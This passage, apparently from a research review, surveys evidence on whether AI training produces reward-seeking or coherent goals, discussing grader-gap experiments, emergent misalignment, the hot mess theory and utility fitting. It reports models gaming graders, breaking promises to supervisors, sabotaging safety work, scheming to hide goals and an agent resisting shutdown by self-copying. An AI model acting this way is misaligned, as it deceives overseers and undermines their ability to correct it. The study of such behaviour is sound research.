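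A motivation can gain influence without being part of the training objective, as long as it leads to high scores. The coding agent gets no points for survival, but the schemer still scores 15 like the others. Drexler's argument gives a reason to think that training won't create a survival drive directly, but it doesn't show that training would remove one that came from somewhere else.

Drexler himself identifies training text as a likely source of self-preserving and power-seeking behaviour. Language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive, gain power and carry out long-term plans, and the models can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. He calls this the mimicry channel, and considers such patterns less worrying than an animal's drives because they depend on context and developers can modify them. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, they are part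 of the mixture of motives that a model has before reinforcement learning begins. How much they mattered later would depend on whether they helped the model score well. For example, an agent that kept its own process running until the last test passed might get more reward than one that didn't.

Drexler worries more about systems that become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. He compares them to social media algorithms, which can cause addiction and polarisation by succeeding at holding people's attention. This is close to reward-seeking, with the public filling the role of the grader.

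### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

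They first wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a choice of programming style that has no right answer. One example is whether to build a list with a loop or with a comprehension, a more compact notation. They then trained two copies of the same model. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded comprehensions and that users preferred loops, and the second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is siding with the grader. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives the measure as:

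grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

The experiment needs the grader's preferences to conflict with the users'. In early trials, the researchers told models about only one party's preferences, and the models inferred everyone else's from them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models tend to recognise this as a test.

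To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

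In the o3 run, the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over three style choices and 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership or EU law, with no grader involved, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

The same method gave more worrying results when the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

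Fixed habits alone don't easily explain these results. A habit of passing tests at any cost, for example, doesn't account for a model that changes its behaviour after reading about a new grader preference. The late snapshot seems to have had something more general, a belief about the grader combined with a tendency to act on it. But this tendency might still be limited to tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

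The effect may not hold across models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader but doesn't always do so.

### Why variety might matter

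Differences in how varied training is could explain why some models become reward-seekers and others don't. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model that sorts training attempts into those where the AI reasons about how to get reward and those where it just does the task. Each approach has its own chance of success, which improves with practice. Whichever succeeds more often becomes more common, and so gets more practice.

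With a single training environment, reasoning about reward can take over either because it is more successful from the start or because it improves fast enough to overtake the other approach. With many environments, an approach also benefits from practice in the others. Learning the subject may be the best way to prepare for one exam, but a student who takes fifty exams in fifty subjects may gain more by learning what examiners look for.

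In the toy model, reward-seeking wins when the number of environments exceeds a critical value. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the higher this value, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The same pattern appeared in simulations where the environments differed from one another. The pattern depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do.

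The second assumption is open to question. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another wanted the model to include a penalty for extra reasoning. *Physics of RL* describes some of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach.

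In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on real training runs. These measurements could help researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the idea that variety favours reward-seeking.

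Training in more varied environments might favour general strategies even when the total amount of training stays the same. If developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over ten environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets 1,000 attempts of practice. With a thousand environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works in every environment gets all 10,000 in both cases.

However, sincerely following instructions also works across environments, so variety alone favours it and reward-seeking equally. Reward-seeking gets its advantage from flawed tasks like the one with the faulty test, where the reward-seeker scores 15 and the sincere agent 13. As training becomes more varied, we should therefore expect models to rely less on separate habits, but which general strategy replaces them will depend a lot on how accurate the graders are.

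### Do traits change together?

Another way to look for unity is to train one kind of behaviour and see whether others change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can also make it misbehave in unrelated areas, for example by giving harmful advice or deceiving people. This is called emergent misalignment. If a model consisted of separate habits, such training should affect little besides its code.

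*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) reviews several follow-up studies. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to toxic personas. Strengthening these patterns made the model misbehave across a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses patterns associated with being a helpful assistant, and that reactivating them can largely undo the damage. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model factual knowledge about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments that rewarded cheating. Around when it learned to cheat, the model also started to do other things that nobody had rewarded, including attempting to sabotage safety work.

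A remedy called inoculation prompting tells the model to misbehave during training, which makes it less likely to misbehave later without those instructions. This is plausibly because the same act suggests a different character depending on whether it was requested. Someone who writes insecure code when asked to is following instructions, whereas someone who slips it into a customer's program is being malicious.

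In 2026, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a broader account, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Under this account, rewarding the Assistant for one dishonest act could make it more dishonest in general. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* gives the example of a model that can imitate rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Training on examples of good answers makes the model sound more like Bob and Alice, though it may still be able to imitate Larry.

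The same post argues that strong reinforcement learning doesn't fit this account. Under enough pressure, a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read, which we wouldn't expect if training only selected among human-like characters. Such training may also produce strategies that no character in the training text used. On this view, the persona account works best for light training, and selection for reward matters more as training gets heavier. That seems plausible, but nobody has established where the change happens, or whether there is a clear one.

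### Training good behaviour in one domain

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does. They generated realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and the model should avoid updating the whole fleet for cosmetic reasons.

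They then trained two models with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from a model whose extra 5% contained only health conversations. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained on the conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits showed no significant improvement, so the conversations alone don't explain the effect.

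The trained model also refused more requests. It refused 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% in everyday chat, compared with 1.5%. But among cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Good behaviour was also fairly hard to undo. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The trained model was also less affected by later training on bad medical advice than a comparison model was, but the comparison model hadn't been through any reinforcement learning, so the difference might come from reinforcement learning in general.

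In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect their synthetic data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

All this counts against entirely separate habits, but the unity is only partial. Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared existing OpenAI models on a large set of alignment evaluations. If each model had a single good or bad character, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the others. The average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A single underlying factor could account for 28.2% of the variation, which is more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The model that cheats at coding and behaves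 well in chat also shows that training can leave different motives in different contexts.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026), who led the original work on emergent misalignment, argues that researchers need concepts that correspond more closely to how training works, and recommends describing models in terms of cognitive patterns. This vocabulary is useful because it doesn't assume in advance that training produces either one goal or a mixture of motives, since a pattern can be as broad as a persona or as narrow as a preference for double quotes.

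### Character and long-term goals

Even a fully unified character wouldn't amount to a single long-term goal. Suppose an accountant is honest with clients, friends and the tax office. Knowing this helps us predict how she'll answer an awkward question, but not whether she is saving for a house or hoping to become a politician. Honesty affects how she pursues her plans, but she could be just as honest without any long-term plans. Instrumental convergence depends on such plans, so a unified character isn't enough to produce it.

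A model can have a stable character without any obvious plan behind it, as a small experiment shows. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained 60 copies of a small language model on questions that were mostly about the model itself, and let each copy score its own answers from 0 to 9. The copies saw the same questions in the same order but developed different personalities. Some claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and one said that its answer deserved full marks. Most were fairly consistent from one question to the next. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the copies only answered questions, so their consistency is weak evidence of what they would do with a long task and the means to act.

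Reward-seeking can be uniform in a similar way. When asked for a random odd number, a late snapshot from the o3 run noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. On a coding task, the same tendency might lead it to use double quotes if the grader rewarded them. The model would be following one rule in both cases, but its target would change with each grader, and it might have no further use for power once it had its score.

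Conversely, a system can have more than one long-term aim. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others. It may care about both all the time, but an AI could also scheme for different things in different situations.

A character could include a long-term goal. Language models learn from text full of ambitious people and power-hungry machines, and training could pick out one of those characters by accident. Because traits tend to spread, the ambition might then appear in areas where nobody had trained or tested for it. Developers who find a model cheating on coding tasks therefore have good reason to check whether it is also dishonest elsewhere. To conclude that it has a long-term plan, they would need different evidence, such as signs that it gives up reward now for an advantage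 in a later task.

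## Are AI failures consistent or erratic?

An AI pursuing a goal that nobody intended would tend to fail in the same direction each time it attempted a task, whereas an AI without such a goal might fail differently each time. Researchers can look for this difference by giving a model the same task many times and comparing its mistakes. This tests coherence in the sense of consistent errors across repeated runs.

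### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that familiar stories about misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning that it will pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this, partly because humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet but constantly change their aims and sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they almost never seemed to have a clear alternative goal. Their behaviour depended on minor details such as the wording of the prompt.

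He tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the smarter one set of judges considered an entity, the less coherent the other set generally considered it.

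Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed sharply about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Someone with a dozen unrelated hobbies may avoid undermining themselves even though a single fixed utility function explains their behaviour badly. Judges may also have found the plans of cleverer creatures harder to follow. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so because we understand fewer of its actions.

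His most important qualification concerns how much an incoherent agent can still achieve. He proposed, roughly:

effective capability = total capability × share of it applied coherently

Suppose one system has a total capability of 10, in arbitrary units, and applies 90% of it coherently, giving an effective capability of 9. A second system has a total of 100 and applies only 30% coherently, giving an effective capability of 30. The second system is much less coherent but over three times as effective. Even if intelligence does reduce coherence, then, a smarter AI could still become better at achieving its goals. This weakens Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion that people should worry less about existential risk from errors in an AI's values. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* likewise judged his arguments reasonable but too weak to give his conclusions significant support.

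### Bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the theory in terms of two statistical quantities, bias and variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this into a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their basic equations are:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

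For numerical answers, error is the average squared distance from the correct answer. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the model's own average. If the correct answer is 10, four attempts might go like this:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
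| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 12, 14, 12, 14 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The models in the top two rows are equally inaccurate, but one is wrong in the same way every time and the other is right on average. The model in the bottom row makes a consistent mistake with slight variation. Hägele and colleagues scored a whole set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

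Statisticians normally use this method to study a training procedure by training many models and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead ran a single trained model at least 30 times on each question. The runs differed in the model's random choices while generating text and, on the exam questions, in the worked examples in the prompt.

For software tasks, each automatic test was scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. The error is all bias if the model never passes the test, and 90% variance if it passes nine times in ten. Across many tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a model that has failed a test would pass it on another run.

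### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions on topics such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For these last questions, the target was the answer the question writers had labelled safe.

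Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long each model reasoned about them, and software tasks by how many actions it took. Error-incoherence rose with length in every setting, but the rate depended on the model. On the software tasks, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest among the models, which included o4-mini. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost identical levels and slopes, although the larger ones got more questions right. In one of the most variable cases, a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

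A model usually reasons for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question by whether their reasoning was longer or shorter than the median for that question. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on software tasks when they split attempts by number of actions.

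This makes it unlikely that difficulty is the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes more varied errors. Suppose a question has one wrong option that looks right at a glance and two that only a long, convoluted argument would support. Short attempts that go wrong will mostly end in the tempting option, while long ones will be spread over all three. Any reasoner might show this pattern, because it comes from the question's answer options.

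On long software tasks, a larger share of the failures were on tests the same model could pass on another run. One commenter thought this result was trivial, since models make more mistakes on complex tasks and mistakes add variance. But difficulty alone can also lower error-incoherence, which is 0 when a task is so hard that the model fails every test on every run.

### Does size make errors more consistent?

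The results for model size are much less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on MMLU. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the team describes the rise as noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard ones.

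A model can therefore improve on both bias and variance and still get a higher error-incoherence score. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 4, so half its error is variance. A larger model has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 2. Its total error is 3 instead of 8, but two thirds of that error is variance.

The team also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts some numbers to reduce a score. Here it moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. An ordinary algorithm produced 20,000 example paths, and networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict each next step. Each network then generated its own paths towards the bottom from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each. One bad step affected all the later ones because each step began where the previous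 one ended.

Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. This is some evidence against the worry that training produces a powerful optimiser before it produces the right goal. However, the networks only had to copy one procedure on one surface. They also made no random choices, so the variance is between starting points rather than repeated runs of the same task.

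RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to how the team presented its results on model size. The original abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but in most experiments larger models were about as consistent as smaller ones or more consistent. With Google's Gemma 3 models on MMLU, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. RobertM first claimed that consistency increased with size in almost every experiment, but corrected this after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed to mixed results.

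Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three kinds of evidence showed a strong link between intelligence and error-incoherence. But those two, the 2023 survey and the imitation optimiser, do not compare the repeated errors of working language models, so RobertM's reading seems to fit the most relevant evidence better. Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious claim, that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent, fits all the results.

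### Second attempts and averages

Averaging several answers is an easy way to remove some of the variation. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. For example, if bias² and variance both start at 4, error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 1 and error-incoherence to 0.2, while averaging sixteen reduces the variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence to about 0.06.

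Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also improved their accuracy, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. A larger budget lets a model reason for longer on every question and perhaps catch its own mistakes. This is compatible with the earlier finding about long reasoning, which concerned attempts that ran long without the model being told to reason for longer. Those attempts may have run long because the model was struggling. These unprompted differences in length affected error-incoherence much more than the budget did.

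An agent that acts in the world often can't average over repeated attempts. It can draft an email sixteen times and send the best version, but once it has deleted a customer's database, it may have no way to try again. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and irreversible actions make correction difficult. A divided system of the kind Drexler recommends could still compare several plans before carrying one out. This would reduce erratic planning errors, but not mistakes that every copy of the planner makes.

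Agents now take on far longer jobs than the models of summer 2025 could manage. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a related measurement for long tasks, the Variance Amplification Factor. It divides the variance in success rates among long tasks by the variance among short ones. Because both variances measure differences between tasks, a high value wouldn't show whether a model repeats its mistakes on any particular task.

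However, the reasoning behind this measure shows why the scoring method matters. If every step has an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, an agent will finish about 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and under 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. Outcomes vary a lot at a hundred steps but hardly at all at five hundred, where nearly every attempt fails. If researchers record only success or failure, the agent will look very consistent on the longest tasks, even though it may fail at a different step each time. Real errors also tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a confused agent is likely to stay confused.

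Repeating the original experiment on newer agents would therefore require detailed scores for each task, such as the results of many separate tests. If each task is scored only as a pass or fail, error-incoherence might fall because the agents have developed a steady bias, or just because the tasks are too hard for them.

### What the ratio leaves out

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it doesn't measure how large or frequent the errors are. If the correct answer is 10, a model that alternates between 9.99 and 10.01 has an error-incoherence of 1, and so does one that alternates between 7 and 13. RobertM points out that a superintelligence that dominated humanity could therefore count as more incoherent than a human. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the ratio doesn't measure overall error, but thinks it would still be better for a powerful model's remaining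 errors to be mostly variance, because a model that pursued an unintended goal in one run would be less likely to pursue the same goal in the next.

If AI failures were erratic, that would be some reassurance against a plan that needed many copies of a model to cooperate over months, but much less against a disaster that a single run could cause. An AI that controls a chemical plant could still cause a disaster by opening the wrong valve once in a million runs, even if it chose a different valve each time.

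Another criticism is that a model can make consistent errors because it lacks the ability to do better. Hägele and colleagues present such errors, which they measure as bias, as a sign of misalignment, the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But a coding model that has never encountered an old programming language may fail the same test on all 30 runs, and their method counts this as pure bias. RobertM applies the point to the imitation optimiser, where the smallest networks had a lot of bias only because they were too weak to follow the path. They had no propensity (a tendency, as opposed to an ability) to go anywhere else.

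Sohl-Dickstein found this objection confusing, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true by definition, but the cause matters for forecasting. More training will probably fix the failures of a model that doesn't know the language, but it may only make a model that fails on purpose better at hiding that. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by offering the model a reward or a hint and seeing whether its score improves.

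Variance also doesn't always mean confusion. Another commenter observed that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If a researcher treated "rock" as the correct answer, this player would look highly erratic, even though every move served the same goal.

The team also offered a theoretical reason to expect erratic behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning each state leads to the next according to some rule, and only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems act as optimisers of a fixed goal. RobertM replied, with help from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare. Training doesn't pick a system at random, so a property's rarity is little evidence of whether training will produce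 it. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about English and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard to get nearly every useful property. But companies are already working hard to build systems that finish long tasks, so the argument gives no reason to think those companies will fail.

### How the claims changed

In the discussion under RobertM's post, one of the study's co-authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related to each other. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much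 more hastily than the paper.

The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues uses "error incoherence" where the original usually had just "incoherence". It calls the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of untrained goals. The original said that the findings shifted alignment research priorities, while the revision says that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how it is graded. The revision also adds that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

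*The Hot Mess of AI* itself changed less. The abstract on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR still states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, while the revised abstract applies this only to their failures. The revised abstract keeps the forecast that AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which is the claim the experiments support least. The experiments do support the claim that, on tasks with a known answer, the errors of 2025's models varied more from run to run as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

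### Hidden and open-ended goals

RobertM's most serious objection is that the study more or less assumes away schemers, which hide their real goals during training and testing. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias.

Both are partly right. Suppose a schemer takes the GPQA exam and wants a good mark so that its developers will deploy it. It tries its best on every question, so none of its mistakes are deliberate, and its error-incoherence could match that of an equally able but harmless model. If it later got the chance to act on its real goal, its failures might be very consistent, as Sohl-Dickstein expects, but nobody could have predicted this from its exam results.

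Johnston argues more modestly that if powerful models turn out to fail mostly erratically, this counts somewhat against the theory that their abilities develop faster than their alignment. A capable optimiser with the wrong goal has no reason to act at random in most situations, so its failures should usually be consistent. He thinks the present results give only "extremely weak" support to the idea that far more capable systems will fail through confusion more often than through scheming. That assessment seems about right for goals that would affect behaviour during a test, but too generous for goals a model has reason to hide.

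Bias can't be measured on open-ended tasks in the same way, because they have no correct answer. Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the questions about shutdown and similar topics, converted each free-text answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the answers were. The spread generally grew with longer reasoning. But an agent's answers can differ a lot even if its goal stays the same. An agent with the goal of avoiding shutdown might plead with its user in one run, copy itself to another server in the next, and hide a fault in a third. To find the common goal, researchers would have to guess it and then check whether each run moved towards it. Testing whether a model's preferences are consistent requires a different experiment, in which the model chooses between outcomes in many situations.

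Consistent failures are easiest to predict when training itself rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what the developers intended

They believe their tasks had no serious flaws of the second kind. Where such flaws exist, they worry that a more capable model will vary less and follow the training objective more closely, until nearly all its remaining error comes from the objective itself. The coding agent with a faulty test is a simple example, since a better agent will satisfy the faulty test more reliably. The late snapshot of o3 that broke its promise in 87% of runs is another. If every run had the same chance of a broken promise, its error-incoherence would be only 0.13, which means its error would be mostly consistent.

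## Do current models keep the same goals across situations?

Exam mistakes reveal little about which outcomes in the world a model would prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between such outcomes and concluded that the larger models had value systems of their own. How much this matters for safety depends on whether the models' answers stay the same when the question is asked differently, and whether those answers predict what the models do when working on a task.

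### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the options and asked again, to get the percentage of the time that the model chose each outcome.

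They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce those percentages. Each outcome x gets an average utility, μx, and a variance, σx², which allows for noise in the model's choices. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a rival outcome has an average utility of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

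The fitted function uses 1,000 numbers, two for each outcome, to predict choices between 124,750 possible pairs. Its predictions of choices left out of the fit became steadily more accurate as the AI models got larger. These predictions would be poor if a model's preferences had no consistent order.

Other tests of coherence, here meaning consistent preferences, gave similar results. The largest models had circular preferences among fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. The value they placed on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted value of its prizes than it was for smaller models. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

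GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

A model can rank things consistently without having goals about them, so consistent rankings are limited evidence of goals. For example, a model asked which of two cities has more people will also give answers that fit a single scale, and a larger model will probably make fewer mistakes. Those answers don't show that the model wants cities to grow. The models may similarly have been reporting which outcomes people tend to consider better. Larger models' utilities were more alike, and the team suspects this is because the models learned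 from much of the same text.

The same method also finds utility functions for characters that a model plays. When the team had a model answer as American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One model can therefore express very different preferences depending on a single line in the prompt. The default assistant's preferences matter more in practice, because models are mostly used as the assistant, but they may be no more deeply embedded in the network than the politicians' preferences are.

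The team also found a sign of inconsistency over time. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, and GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On one such curve, a sum due in D months is worth its face value divided by 1 + 0.1D. Someone who discounts this way prefers $1,000 today to $1,050 in a month, which is worth only about $955 to them. But they prefer $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because the two are worth about $457 and $455 to them today. A year later, if they still discount in the same way, they will change their mind and take the $1,000. An agent like this would make long-term plans and then abandon them, but separate questions in a single sitting can't establish whether a model would do so.

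### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the questions affected the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software logs. The rankings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated throughout.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. They asked five leading models 180 survey questions about social attitudes, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first, or to act as a careers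 coach instead of a hiring manager, could change which tone it favoured.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined how GPT-4o values lives in different countries. It again favoured some nationalities on a four-point scale that forced it to prefer one country or the other, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale with a neutral option. The researchers conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question.

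The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given how close the choices were. The 500 outcomes included saving a terminally ill child and receiving a parrot, and a ranking that gets such pairs right will look similar in any language, even if many close calls change. The choice between two versions of one cover letter is a close call. People's clear preferences, such as for a holiday over a root canal, also rarely depend on the wording, but a recruiter's choice between two similar candidates may depend on whose letter came first.

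Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and argued that this was how the models expressed indifference when forced to pick. Treating these cases as ties made the fitted utilities more accurate, which supports their interpretation. The neutral answers about nationality could also mean indifference, but a model might instead have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. In either case, the model will still show the forced-choice behaviour when it has to choose, so a forecast of what it will do has to include the format of the decision as well as the model's supposed values.

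### Measuring goal-directedness

A different approach is to start from behaviour and ask how well a goal explains it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test for the intentional stance into a number. They take a possible goal, work out how agents of every level of skill would behave if they pursued it, and compare the best of these predictions with random guessing:

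goal-directedness = average log-probability of the behaviour under the best goal-based prediction − the same average under random guessing

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5, which scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The best goal-based prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, which scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts which way each will go.

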